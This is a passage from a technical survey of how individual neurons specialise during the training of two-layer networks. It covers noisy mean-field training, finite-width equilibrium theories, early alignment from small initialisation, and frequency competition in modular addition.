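In 2023, Suzuki, Wu and colleagues proved in *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics* that noisy training needs far fewer examples than a kernel method. With n examples, the error rate is at most of order k² log²(k)·d/n. Once n exceeds a multiple of k⁶ log⁴(k)·d², the network very probably classifies every input correctly. With constants set to 1, k = 4 and d = 100, an error rate of 10% takes about 31,000 examples, against 10⁸ for a kernel method. Perfect classification takes 1.5 × 10⁸, so the second guarantee has no advantage over the kernel method at this size.

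The width and the number of steps in the theorem are both of order exp(k² log²(k)·d), up to constants in the exponent, for the reason just given for high dimension. The neurons need large weights on the relevant coordinates to compute the parity, and the solution constructed in the proof has a divergence of order k log²(k)·d from the Gaussian g. The product of λ and this divergence must stay below the gain in loss, so λ can be at most about 1/(k log²(k)·d). The landscape's height H can be k, so H/λ is of order k² log²(k)·d.

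Suzuki and colleagues weaken the dependence on λ by annealing, starting with strong noise and halving λ in every round. For the logistic loss, the slope is never larger than the loss, so it shrinks as the loss falls, and H/λ stays bounded however small λ becomes. For parity, however, this bound is again of order k² log²(k)·d, and the exponent remains proportional to d.

Their XOR experiment needed far fewer resources. They trained 2,000 neurons for 10,000 steps with λ = 0.1/d, in up to 150 dimensions and with up to 2,000 examples. Test accuracy rose above chance once n exceeded a multiple of d and was almost perfect once n exceeded a multiple of d², as the theory predicts. With constants set to 1, the theorem would require about 10¹²⁵ neurons at d = 150. The theorem's sample sizes therefore look realistic, unlike its computing requirements. Nitanda and colleagues have since removed the exponential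 width requirement for this problem. Suzuki and colleagues left open whether plain noisy gradient descent can solve it in a number of steps polynomial in d, as some algorithms designed for such targets can.

### What specialisation means for a wandering neuron

At equilibrium, the neurons keep moving even though their distribution ρ\* no longer changes. Suppose the landscape has two equally deep wells, one at each of two teacher neurons. A student neuron stays in one well for a time of order exp(h/λ), crosses to the other, and eventually returns. Over a long enough run, every student neuron spends equal time at each teacher neuron, so its specialisation to either one is temporary.

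The theorems describe quite precisely the proportion of neurons near a feature at a given moment. Nitanda's bound implies that, at equilibrium, the joint distribution of all m neurons has a divergence of at most R²/(2λ) from m independent draws from ρ\*, or R²/(2λm) per neuron. For R = 1, λ = 0.1 and m = 10,000, the bound per neuron is 0.0005. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that a neuron lies in any given region is then within 0.016 of its value under ρ\*. If 30% of ρ\* lies near a feature, each neuron is there with a probability between 28.4% and 31.6%, and the average fraction of neurons there lies in the same range. The rate in m may improve further, since the divergence of a single particle in comparable interacting systems is of order 1/m² rather than 1/m. *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (2026) studies this question for noisy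 training.

At low noise, a neuron may stay in its well for longer than any training run, which makes its specialisation permanent in practice. But the proportions of neurons in the two wells change only when neurons cross between them, so unless the proportions start at their equilibrium values, convergence takes at least as long as a typical stay. In a run too short for most neurons to cross, their starting positions largely determine which well each one is in, and the equilibrium distribution can't be used to predict this.

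### Theories of the equilibrium at finite width

Another approach calculates the equilibrium of a finite network directly, without following its training. With squared loss and weight decay, networks trained with noise for long enough are samples from a Bayesian posterior, in which the weights have a Gaussian prior and a parameter κ² sets the assumed noise in the labels. In the notation of mean-field Langevin dynamics, κ² corresponds to λ/m.

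In this posterior, each neuron's weights depend on those of all the others. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) replaces these interactions with their average effect. The neurons become independent draws from one distribution, which must reproduce the average output assumed in the calculation. Physicists also call this a mean-field theory, but it is an approximation at finite m and does not require the 1/m scaling. At infinite width, with a factor of 1/√m in front of the network, it reduces to kernel regression.

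For a parity target, the theory predicts an abrupt start to learning. Take a ReLU neuron with a small weight s on each of the k relevant coordinates and zero elsewhere, in a network with output factor m^(−γ). Its negative log-probability is a constant plus ½Qs², where

Q = dk/σ_w² + σ_a²C/(κ²m^(2γ)) − σ_a²D²/(κ⁴m^(2γ)).

Here σ_w²/d and σ_a² are the prior variances of the input and output weights, and C and D depend only on k. The first term comes from weight decay, and the second penalises large activations. The third, the signal, contains the neuron's correlation with the target. As κ falls, the signal grows fastest, and when Q reaches zero the neurons start to align. This is a symmetry-breaking transition, because the neurons no longer weight all coordinates equally. If the weight-decay term dominates the activation penalty, the critical κ² is proportional to 1/√(dk). The formula assumes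 unlimited data and neurons concentrated along the best direction.

Göring and colleagues compared the theory with a network of 512 ReLU neurons trained on the product of 4 out of 35 coordinates. The component of the network's output along the target stayed at zero up to a critical number of examples and then jumped. The theory reproduced the jump and roughly where it occurred, while kernel regression gave only a gradual rise. After the jump, though, the network's test error dropped much faster than the theory predicted. Only 9 of the 512 trained neurons were strongly correlated with the target, and only these had much larger weights on the four relevant coordinates than on the rest. The theory instead gave a narrow distribution in which all neurons aligned slightly with the target.

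Their explanation is a feedback they call input feature selection. All neurons respond to the same remaining error, but better-aligned ones receive larger updates, and as these reduce the error, weight decay comes to dominate the updates of the others. To imitate this without restoring the interactions, they gave each input coordinate j its own weight-decay strength, approximately 1/⟨wⱼ²⟩ for a wide network, where ⟨wⱼ²⟩ is the mean squared weight on that coordinate. For example, an irrelevant coordinate with a mean square of 1/35 keeps a strength of 35, while the strength for a relevant one whose mean square has risen to 1 falls to 1, which lets its weights grow further.

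The extended theory, MF-ARD (for automatic relevance determination), closely matched the test error of trained networks over a grid of noise levels and sample sizes, including a range in which moderate noise reduced the number of examples needed. The simpler theory failed because its distribution had too few neurons far from the average. Its assumption that neurons are independent draws from one distribution was not the cause, since MF-ARD makes the same assumption. Like the theorems above, MF-ARD predicts what proportion of neurons will specialise but not which ones.

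Göring and colleagues also proved that the critical κ² is of order 1/√k in the extended theory, compared with 1/√(dk) in the simpler one. Ignoring constants, these differ by a factor of about 6 for d = 35. The proof assumes that the relevant coordinates already have a slightly larger mean square than the others, so it shows how an existing asymmetry grows but not how it arises.

Göring, Nam and colleagues (*How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data*, ICML 2026) and Göring, Mingard and colleagues (*Weight Anisotropy in Mean-Field Theory*, ICML 2026) argue that the standard theory falls short because it tracks only averages, which cannot show that weights spread more widely on some coordinates than on others. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (*Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, 2026) use scaling arguments, rather than numerical solutions of such equations, to predict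 how the critical number of examples depends on input dimension, width and the scaling of the output.

MF-ARD depends on the choice of axes. It was tested on targets that involve only a few coordinates, including a single-index target that depended on 2 of 18 Gaussian inputs. With Gaussian inputs and Gaussian initial weights, rotating the target direction doesn't affect how well a standard network learns. But if the direction were spread evenly over all 18 coordinates, each would have the same mean squared weight, and MF-ARD's separate weight-decay strengths could not single out that direction.

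## Small initialisation: neurons that at first move independently

Like infinite width and added noise, starting all the weights close to zero makes a neuron's path easier to analyse, and it works at any finite width. The network's output is then negligible for a while, so each neuron moves almost independently of the others. This phase covers only the beginning of training, but the neurons' directions often settle during it.

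### Why direction settles before norm

As in the mean-field derivation, the squared loss of the network f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x) splits into a constant, a term for each neuron's correlation with the target, −E[y aⱼσ(wⱼ·x)], and an interaction term for each pair, ½aᵢaⱼE[σ(wᵢ·x)σ(wⱼ·x)]. Suppose σ is the ReLU and every aⱼ and |wⱼ| is about r. A neuron's correlation term is then of order r², while its interactions with all the others add up to at most about m·r⁴, so the ratio of interactions to correlation is at most about m·r². When this ratio is small, the mean-field landscape Ψ reduces to V, which does not change as the neurons move. For m = 10,000, the ratio is 0.0001 if r = 0.0001, but it is 1 if r = 0.01, and there may then be no independent phase.

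Let D(w) be the average of y·x over the data, counting only inputs with w·x > 0. While the output is negligible, a ReLU neuron obeys

dw/dt = a·D(w),  da/dt = w·D(w).

These equations keep a² − |w|² constant. If |a| = |w| at the start, then a = s|w| throughout, with a fixed sign s = ±1. Now write ω = w/|w| for the neuron's direction and G(ω) = ω·D(ω) = E[yσ(ω·x)] for its correlation with the target. The equations become

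dω/dt = s(D(ω) − G(ω)ω),  d(log|w|)/dt = sG(ω).

The direction climbs sG on the unit sphere at a speed that does not depend on the norm. The norm grows exponentially but starts very small.

A linear target, y = 2θ·x with |θ| = 1 and Gaussian inputs, shows the difference in timing. Here D(w) = θ for every w, because x and −x contribute equally to E[y·x] and exactly one of them activates the neuron. For s = +1 and a start perpendicular to θ, the overlap with θ is tanh(t) and the norm is its initial value times cosh(t):

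| Time | Overlap with θ | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.00015 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 0.02 |
| 9.9 | 1.00000 | 1 |

Starting from a norm 1,000 times smaller would add 6.9 units to the time needed to reach norm 1 but would not change the overlaps. Li and colleagues analyse the case where the output weights are instead fixed at 1. The direction then turns at a speed proportional to 1/|w|, so alignment is even faster.

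### Early alignment on a finite training set

With n training examples, D(w) = (1/n) Σ yₖxₖ, where the sum runs over the examples that activate the neuron. D(w) is constant within each cone of weight vectors that activate the same examples. A direction can be a resting point only if it is parallel to D(w), so each cone contains at most one, and most contain none. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, called these directions extremal vectors. They argued that, as the initial scale goes to zero, the trained network computes one of finitely many functions, which depend on the data but not on the width.

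In one experiment, they trained 200 neurons to fit the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 at five points on a line. Training from small initial weights usually produced straight segments between the points, whereas larger weights produced a more irregular curve. The kinks of the individual neurons first moved and merged while the training loss stayed almost constant, and then the loss fell.

*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) gives a full proof for training inputs that are perpendicular to one another. Example k can then change only the component of w along xₖ. A neuron with a positive output weight responds more and more to the positively labelled examples that activate it and stops responding to the negatively labelled ones. It never begins to respond to an example that did not activate it initially.

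The theorem describes two groups of neurons. Neurons in the first group have positive output weights and are active on every positively labelled example at the start, and they all align with D₊, the sum of yₖxₖ/n over those examples. The second group is the counterpart for negative output weights and negative labels. The group whose examples have the larger sum of squared labels grows first and fits those examples, and the network then stays near a saddle point until the other group grows. All other neurons stay small during these phases. For a small enough initial scale, the training loss converges to zero, and as that scale goes to zero, the weight norm of the learned network approaches the smallest of any network that fits the data.

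The proof requires at least one neuron in each group. With ten positive labels, a random neuron belongs to the positive group with probability 1/2,048, so a network with 10,000 neurons has about five in that group. With 30 positive labels, the probability is about one in two billion. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) treats narrower networks by tracking each neuron as it moves towards its own vector, the sum over the examples that activated it at the start and whose labels share its sign.

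*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) replaced the heuristic argument of 2018 with a quantitative theorem for general data. It assumes that the weights start at size λ/√m and that G has no saddle points on the sphere. After a time proportional to log(1/λ), each neuron covered by the theorem is either nearly parallel to an extremal vector (up to sign) or inactive on all the training data, in which case it never moves again. The theorem excludes neurons that start very close to the direction they move away from, a small fraction of a wide network, because they can take arbitrarily long to leave it.

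The required λ does not depend on the width, so the result also holds in the mean-field limit. For general data, it is unclear how the required λ depends on the number of examples and the input dimension. The number of extremal vectors is also unknown in general, but it is between one and four in the cases that theorists have analysed to the end of training.

### When alignment prevents a fit

Boursier and Flammarion's title refers to a drawback of alignment, which they demonstrate with three training points. The inputs are (−0.99, 1), (0, 1) and (0.99, 1), where the second coordinate acts as a bias, and the labels are 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can fit these labels exactly. Yet Boursier and Flammarion proved that, for data of this kind and a small enough λ, gradient flow at every width ends at the least-squares linear fit. In this example, that fit predicts 0.7 at all three points, with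 a loss of 0.09.

Every pair of inputs has a positive inner product, so an example that activates a neuron with positive output weight also turns the neuron towards the other two examples. Soon every such neuron is either active on all three points or on none. The ReLU is linear where it is active, so the network's predictions are linear on the data. A neuron active on only the rightmost point could improve the fit, but none is left. Neurons with negative output weights stay near zero, because growing would increase the loss.

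This is consistent with the Chizat–Bach theorem, which relies on a smooth flow to preserve the neurons' coverage. With the ReLU's kink and finitely many examples, all the neurons in a region can leave it in finite time. Maennel and colleagues had noticed that infinitesimal initialisation could leave too few directions to fit the data, but they expected that, at realistic scales, small neurons left in the other cones could grow later. In the three-point example, this later growth does not happen when the initial scale is below a fixed threshold.

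Failing to fit the training data isn't always harmful. For a restricted data model, *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) proves that with at least about d³ log d examples, the trained network stays close to the least-squares solution at every width. If the true relation is linear, this stops a wide network from fitting the noise. But the threshold is high. With constants set to 1, it is about 4.6 million examples for d = 100.

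### Every neuron specialises: clustered data

Extremal vectors often combine many examples, so a neuron that aligns with one has not necessarily specialised to a feature of the task. Abedsoltan and colleagues proved a result about such features that covers every neuron. Their theorem uses K overlapping Gaussian clusters in d = 2K dimensions. Cluster c has mean μ_c, identity covariance and label h₃(v_c·x), where h₃ is the normalised cubic Hermite polynomial. The μ_c and v_c are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. A ReLU network trains by gradient flow on the population loss, starting with output weights of zero and input weights of length ε in random directions.

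The correlation of a direction ω with the target can be calculated exactly. Let b_c = ω·μ_c and ρ_c = ω·v_c, and let p be the standard normal density. Then

G(ω) = −(1/(K√6)) Σ_c b_c p(b_c) ρ_c³.

A random direction ω almost surely has G(ω) ≠ 0. Since da/dt = |w|·G(ω) at the start, the output weight a immediately takes the sign of G(ω), and from then on the neuron increases |G(ω)|.

Because each ρ_c is cubed, concentrating on one cluster is better than mixing several. If two clusters have equal b_c, splitting a squared length of 1 equally between their two ρ_c gives ρ_c³ terms that sum to 0.71, while putting it all into one gives 1. Every critical point with G ≠ 0 that mixes clusters is therefore unstable, and there are only finitely many of them, so the starting directions that lead to them have probability zero. At the remaining critical points, the neuron lies in the plane of a single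 cluster, with an overlap of 0.89 with v_c and 0.46 with μ_c, up to sign.

By symmetry, an isolated neuron is equally likely to end at any of the K clusters, independently of the other neurons. If m ≥ K log(K/η), then with probability at least 1 − η every cluster gets at least one neuron. For K = 25 and η = 0.01, 196 neurons are enough.

The last step is to show that neurons in the full network behave like isolated ones. Up to any fixed time T, the network's output is at most of order m·ε². Grönwall's inequality then bounds the difference between a neuron's direction and that of its isolated copy by C(T)·m·ε², where C(T) grows exponentially with T. For any required accuracy, one can choose T large enough for all the isolated neurons to align, and then ε small enough to make the difference negligible.

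The order of these choices limits the theorem. At time T the output is still close to zero, so the neurons have specialised before the network has begun to fit the target, and the theorem does not guarantee that they stay specialised. T can also be long. For K = 25, the correlation is about 0.00005 at a typical random direction, compared with 0.0019 at a specialised maximum, and alignment takes thousands of units of time by a rough estimate. Because C(T) is exponential in T, the theorem may require an ε far below any practical initial scale.

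The experiments in the same paper used more realistic training: 500,000 examples, the Adam optimiser, trained biases, several label functions, and nonzero initial output weights. Besides the experiment with 25 clusters, Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks on 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, where the means and predictive directions were no longer all perpendicular. The percentages of active neurons with a specialisation score of at least 0.9 were:

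| Predictive directions per cluster | ReLU | GELU | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22% | 75% | 75% | 40% |
| Three | 24% | 71% | 95% | 63% |

More than 99% of the specialised ReLU neurons responded mostly to their own cluster, a much higher share than with 25 clusters. But most active ReLU neurons did not specialise. Under the theorem all of them do, so its conclusion doesn't carry over to the end of ordinary training. Because the measurements were taken after training, they can't distinguish neurons that never aligned from those that aligned early and later moved away.

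A second theorem supports the idea that specialisation is useful. When labels are bounded and each input exactly determines its cluster, a ReLU network can learn the task from on the order of K⁷ examples. Standard kernel methods fail with any fixed power of K examples, even if they are given the directions that matter on average over all the clusters. The proof constructs a network of specialised neurons to show that a good fit exists. It assumes that training finds the best fit under a limit on the weights, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would find that fit.

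### Learning in steps

After some neurons have grown and reduced the loss, the rest may still be tiny. They then face a problem like the original one, with the remaining error in place of the labels. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turned this observation into an algorithm that approximates gradient flow from small initialisation. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones, and repeats two steps:

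1. Each dormant neuron independently changes its direction to increase its utility, E[fⱼ(x)·(y − f(x))], where fⱼ is its own output and f is the output of the active neurons. The loss stays flat until the norm of one dormant neuron reaches 1.
2. That neuron becomes active, and all the active neurons together minimise the loss until they stop moving. The loss drops, and the new error defines a new utility for the dormant neurons.

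Each plateau lies near a saddle point where the dormant neurons are exactly zero, so theorists call this saddle-to-saddle learning. An example is the network u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ with target 2x₁ + x₂, uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, and an initial norm of 0.0001 for each pair (uⱼ, vⱼ). Once aligned, the pairs grow at rates 2 and 1, so they become active at about t = 4.6 and t = 9.2. The loss falls from 2.5 to 0.5 and then to 0.

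The activation function affects how many neurons learn the same feature. Suppose two dormant neurons have the same direction and norms of 0.002 and 0.001. For a ReLU neuron with a trained output weight, the norm grows at a rate proportional to itself, so when the larger neuron reaches 1, the smaller one is at 0.5 and both contribute. For a quadratic activation, the norm grows at a rate proportional to its square, so when the larger neuron reaches 1, the smaller one is still at 0.002. It then remains dormant unless there is still error for it to reduce.

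The evidence that gradient flow really follows these steps varies with the type of network:

| Network | Status of Alternating Gradient Flows |
|---|---|
| Diagonal linear, as in the example above | Proved to match gradient flow as the initial scale goes to zero |
| Fully connected linear | Conjectured formulas for the loss levels and jump times, which agree with simulations |
| Quadratic, on modular addition | Proofs for parts of each step, assuming that groups of aligned neurons activate together; the full sequence agrees with simulations |
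| Two-layer networks in general | Open |

For the diagonal case, Kunin and colleagues showed that their algorithm gives the same sequence of jumps that Scott Pesme and Nicolas Flammarion had already proved to be the limit of gradient flow. In fully connected linear networks, the dormant and active objects are directions shared by many neurons, because mixing the hidden neurons linearly can leave the function unchanged. The steps therefore don't show how any one neuron specialises. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) makes the saddle-to-saddle description precise for such networks as the initial scale goes to zero. For nonlinear networks, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) studies how gradient flow moves near a saddle where some of the weights are zero, but its analysis relies on assumptions about the network's output there.

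For ReLU networks, the theorem of Boursier and colleagues on perpendicular inputs gives a rigorous example in which the loss falls in two steps. Kunin and colleagues caution that loss curves in practice are not always visibly stepped. Their description may apply only in some regimes, or a smooth curve may consist of many small steps.

### When independence ends

The neurons stop being independent when their combined output becomes comparable to the labels. If all m neurons are equally large and their outputs add up, this happens at a norm of about 1/√m, or 0.01 for m = 10,000. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) guarantees small norms up to the time

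T = log(1/(√m·ε)) / (4nX),

where ε is the initial scale, n the number of training examples and X a bound on the length of the inputs. For m = 10,000, reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ makes this phase three times as long. A smaller start therefore gives neurons more time to align, but only logarithmically more. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey, notes that the approximation behind early alignment is valid only while the outputs are small, and that extensions to ReLU networks with more than two layers are largely an open problem.

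For a linear target, theorists can follow every neuron beyond this point. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves convergence for gradient descent with two ReLU neurons. At that width, any exact fit has one neuron pointing along θ and the other along −θ. With four or more neurons, infinitely many exact fits have neurons pointing elsewhere, and training that reached one would stay there. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves that small initialisation avoids these fits. The theorem covers Gaussian inputs, any finite width and ordinary stochastic gradient descent on both layers, with one example per step from a fixed training set. With high probability, every neuron aligns with θ or −θ, according to the sign of its output weight, and stays aligned while the weights grow and the network fits the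 target.

The difficult part of the proof is the growth phase, when the neurons interact. Neurons near the same direction stabilise one another, and those near opposite directions interact weakly because they are rarely active on the same input. Even so, the theorem's step count is about 370 million for a target accuracy of ε = 0.1, 100 inputs, 100 neurons and a failure probability of 0.01, with constants set to 1.

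The starting weights also determine how much each neuron ends up contributing. Tsikouras and colleagues showed that, among neurons with the same sign, each neuron's contribution is nearly proportional to the initial value of (|a| + s·θ·w)². If two neurons both start with |a| = |w| = 0.001 and have overlaps of 0.5 and 0 with the direction they will approach, their shares are about 69% and 31%. These shares hardly change after alignment, so small differences in the starting weights persist in the trained network.

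Early alignment is unusually reliable with a linear target because a neuron can keep the direction it first settles in when the network reaches its final fit. This is not true when the teacher has two ReLU neurons. Li and colleagues proved that two student neurons then first align with the bisector between the two teacher neurons, and can specialise only by separating after they have begun to interact.

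## Competition between features inside one neuron

Even when neurons move independently, several features can grow at the same time inside a single neuron, and the neuron specialises in the one that outgrows the rest. The best-studied case is modular addition, where the features are frequencies. He et al. used a lemma about ordinary differential equations to prove that, in an idealised version of early training, a neuron's starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

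### The ODE comparison lemma

In one dimension, two solutions of the same well-behaved differential equation can't cross. The comparison lemma extends this to functions that satisfy only inequalities. Suppose that F(t, x) has bounded slope in x, so that |F(t, x) − F(t, y)| ≤ L|x − y|, and that

dx/dt ≤ F(t, x),  dy/dt ≥ F(t, y),  x(0) ≤ y(0).

Then x(t) ≤ y(t) for as long as both solutions exist.

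To prove this, suppose that x is above y at some time, and let t₀ be the last earlier moment at which they were equal. After t₀ the gap e = x − y is positive, so

de/dt ≤ F(t, x) − F(t, y) ≤ L·e.

Since e(t₀) = 0, Grönwall's inequality gives e ≤ 0 from then on, which is a contradiction. The bound on the slope is necessary because without it, one solution can start level with another and overtake it. For example, x = 0 and x = t² both solve dx/dt = 2√x and start at zero.

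The lemma shows that the larger feature stays larger, but it need not come to dominate the neuron. As with Kunin and colleagues' dormant neurons, the ratio of the larger magnitude to the smaller stays constant if magnitudes grow at a rate proportional to their size, and increases without limit if they grow at a rate proportional to the square of their size. Whether one feature takes over a neuron therefore depends on the growth law as well as on which feature is larger.

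With several variables, the lemma holds only for cooperative systems, in which raising one variable never lowers the rate of change of another. He and colleagues use this version, citing proofs by Erich Kamke and Morris Hirsch, but the main case below needs only one variable.

### The growth of a single frequency

In modular addition with a prime p, each neuron has p input weights u[x], which it uses for both numbers, and p output weights v[j], one for each possible answer j. For inputs x and y, it adds v[j]·σ(u[x] + u[y]) to the score of answer j. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the cross-entropy summed over all p² input pairs.

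At a given frequency, a neuron's input weights contain a cosine with magnitude a and phase φ, and its output weights contain one with magnitude b and phase ψ. In trained networks, ψ = 2φ. With quadratic activation, such a neuron adds a term proportional to cos(ω(x + y − j)) to the score of answer j, where ω is 2π/p times the frequency. This term is largest when j is the correct answer. The even spread of phases across neurons cancels most, but not all, of the remaining error. For p = 23 and x ≠ y, the correct answer scores 10.5 on a common scale, the wrong answers 2x and 2y score 4.75 each, and all the others score −1.

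The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures how far a frequency is from this arrangement. While all weights are tiny, the softmax gives every answer a probability of about 1/p. Gradient flow then increases v[j] if the neuron responds more strongly than average to pairs whose sum is j. For a quadratic neuron with a single frequency, adding up (u[x] + u[y])² over the p pairs with sum j gives

p·a²·(1 + cos(ωj + 2φ)),

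so the output weights move towards a cosine with phase 2φ. If the neuron contains several frequencies, the products of different frequencies add up to zero over the complete addition table. Each frequency therefore obeys its own equations:

da/dt = 2p·ab·cos D
db/dt = p·a²·cos D
dD/dt = −p·(4b + a²/b)·sin D.

The last equation has a plus sign in the bracket because the two phases turn towards each other. The output phase contributes a²/b, and the input phase, which counts twice, contributes 4b. The main text of He and colleagues' paper has a minus sign there, but the appendix has the plus sign, which the paper's phase equations and conservation law both require.

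Alignment and growth reinforce each other, since a small D makes the magnitudes grow faster and large magnitudes make D shrink faster.

### Why the smaller misalignment wins

Suppose that every frequency in the neuron starts with a = b = k. From the first two equations, a² − 2b² has derivative 4p·a²b·cos D − 4p·a²b·cos D = 0, so it keeps its initial value, −k². Similarly, a²b·sin D keeps its initial value, k³·sin D(0). In terms of the growth factor R = b/k,

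a² = 2b² − k² = k²(2R² − 1)  and  sin D = sin D(0) / (R(2R² − 1)).

For a starting misalignment below 90°, substituting these into the equation for b leaves a single scalar equation:

dR/dt = pk·√((2R² − 1)² − sin²D(0)/R²).

All frequencies start at R = 1, and a larger sin D(0) makes the right-hand side smaller at every R. By the comparison lemma, the frequency with the smaller initial misalignment has the larger R at all later times.

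If D starts above 90°, cos D is negative and the magnitudes shrink at first. D still falls, and after it passes 90° the magnitudes grow back through the same values. A frequency that starts at D = 120° therefore doesn't regain its starting magnitude until D reaches 60°, which delays its growth. He and colleagues handle these cases by showing that −b and D form a cooperative system. They call the result a lottery ticket mechanism because random starting phases give each frequency in each neuron a chance of winning.

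The scalar equation also gives the size of the lead. R goes to infinity at pkt = 0.62 if D(0) = 0, and at pkt = 0.67 if D(0) is 1 radian, or 57°. In between, the two frequencies compare as follows:

| Growth of the aligned frequency | Growth of the other frequency | Misalignment of the other frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 57° |
| 2 | 1.7 | 6° |
| 10 | 5.2 | 0.2° |
| 100 | 10 | 0.03° |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.02° |

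Both frequencies align almost immediately, and by then they are nearly the same size. One dominates only after it has grown a great deal.

Typical starting phases make the competition even closer. With p = 23 there are 11 frequencies, and the two smallest misalignments average 15° and 30°. For these values, the scalar equation implies that the winner must grow about 50-fold to become twice as large as the runner-up, and about 500-fold to become ten times as large. The required growth increases roughly as p². For p = 113, the winner must grow more than 1,000-fold to become twice as large as the runner-up.

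The theorem that justifies treating neurons and frequencies separately applies only while the weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size. That is long enough for the phases to align, since reducing a misalignment from 1 radian to 0.01 takes only 3.5-fold growth, but too short for one frequency to dominate. If the outputs of 512 neurons all added up, they would stay small through 500-fold growth only for k below about 0.0001, whereas He and colleagues' simulations with quadratic activation used k = 0.02.

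### The premises, and the role of magnitude

He and colleagues' result on the winning frequency rests on these premises:

- The activation is quadratic.
- Training uses all p² input pairs, with no test set.
- The starting weights are tiny, and all frequencies have the same magnitude in both layers.
- The neuron follows the idealised equations exactly. The proof drops the error terms instead of bounding them.

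For a given neuron, the result holds except with a probability of order p⁻ᶜ, up to logarithmic factors, for some constant c below 1. The exceptions include near-ties between the two best-aligned frequencies. A network with many neurons will contain some exceptions, so the result applies to most neurons. The paper also bounds the time to dominance by a multiple of log(p)/(pk), but for large p this is longer than the period over which the idealised equations hold, so the bound adds little.

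According to the paper's abstract, both initial magnitude and phase decide which frequency wins, but the proof assumes equal magnitudes and covers only the phase. Under the paper's equations, a small difference in magnitude can outweigh a large difference in phase. If a frequency's starting magnitudes are 10% smaller, its growth takes 1/0.9 times as long, so a perfectly aligned frequency diverges at 0.69 instead of 0.62. It then loses to a full-sized frequency that starts 57° out of alignment. A misalignment of 90° delays divergence only to 0.75, the same delay that a 17% smaller start would cause.

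With independent Gaussian starting weights, the magnitudes of a neuron's frequencies have a standard deviation of about half their mean. Magnitude will therefore usually matter more than phase among frequencies less than 90° out of alignment. Simulations by He and colleagues with varied starting values showed effects of both magnitude and phase.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, drop the assumption that the magnitudes are equal. Their network has separate input weights for the two numbers, so each frequency has three magnitudes. In their idealised equations, the winner is the first frequency to diverge. This prediction is weaker, because identifying that frequency requires solving the equations, but it applies to ordinary random weights.

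Wang and colleagues tested their approximation with p = 7 and 50 GELU neurons, running the full training and the idealised equations from the same starting weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency. Of these, 93% ended with the predicted one, whereas guessing among the three frequencies would be right a third of the time. The prediction does not apply to the other half. They do not claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

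Their derivation also explains why frequencies are the right features for this task. In the early equations, the training data enter through matrices that record which answers go with which inputs. For modular addition, these matrices shift a list by a fixed number of places, which does not mix cosines and sines of different frequencies. For the bitwise XOR of two numbers, the same reasoning predicts patterns of +1 and −1 called Hadamard functions, and neurons learned these patterns in an experiment with 64 numbers.

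However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) concludes that training a single neuron on this task does not generally align it with a single frequency. Its weights can still have Fourier structure, but with more than one frequency.

### ReLU neurons and leakage

In the main experiment by He and colleagues, each of the 512 ReLU neurons ended with one dominant frequency, though the experiment met few of these premises. The researchers used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and a standard random initialisation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same single-frequency pattern for a generalised version of modular addition.

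The quadratic activation used in the theory trains less reliably. A few well-aligned neurons grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output, which leaves the others too small. This follows from the same growth law that lets one frequency dominate a neuron.

There is some evidence that ReLU and quadratic activations nevertheless lead to similar solutions. He et al. replaced the activation in the trained ReLU network without retraining it. Accuracy remained at 100% with |z|, z² or z⁴, but fell to about 4% with z or z³, no better than guessing among 23 answers. ReLU is the sum of z/2 and |z|/2, and the linear part cancels when the phases are evenly spread, leaving the absolute value, which is an even function like z². Wang et al. trained networks from scratch with different activations and found that ReLU and quadratic networks could generalise, while linear and tanh networks did poorly.

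In an experiment by He and colleagues, ReLU neurons that started with a single frequency picked up small amounts of others during training. After 30,000 steps, a neuron that started with frequency 1 had some of frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights and some of 2 and 3 in its output weights. He and colleagues also proved that for large p the gradient at r times the original frequency is smaller by a factor of order r². In the output weights it is proportional to 1/(4r² − 1), so the gradient is 20% as large at double the original frequency and 9% as large at triple. Only odd multiples appear in the input weights in both the experiment and the proof, although the formal statement of the result assigns this rule to the output weights.

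This explains why a ReLU neuron roughly keeps a frequency it already has, but not how one frequency comes to dominate a neuron that starts with many. The explanation doesn't cover that case because whether the neuron is active depends on all its frequencies together, so they no longer evolve independently. The evidence for that step is experimental.

### Delayed generalisation

A network trained on only some of the input pairs may answer all of those correctly long before it can answer the others. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. He et al. reproduced it by training on 75% of the pairs for p = 23 with strong weight decay, and divided training into three phases.

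Memorisation lasted for about 2,200 steps. Test accuracy reached about 70% because the network gives the same answer for (x, y) and (y, x), and about 72% of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set. The network was wrong on every other test pair, so this accuracy does not indicate generalisation. Within the training set, it first learned the pairs whose mirror image was also there, while its accuracy on the rest fell to zero. It learned the rest later. By the end of this phase, each neuron had a leading frequency, but other frequencies were still present as noise.

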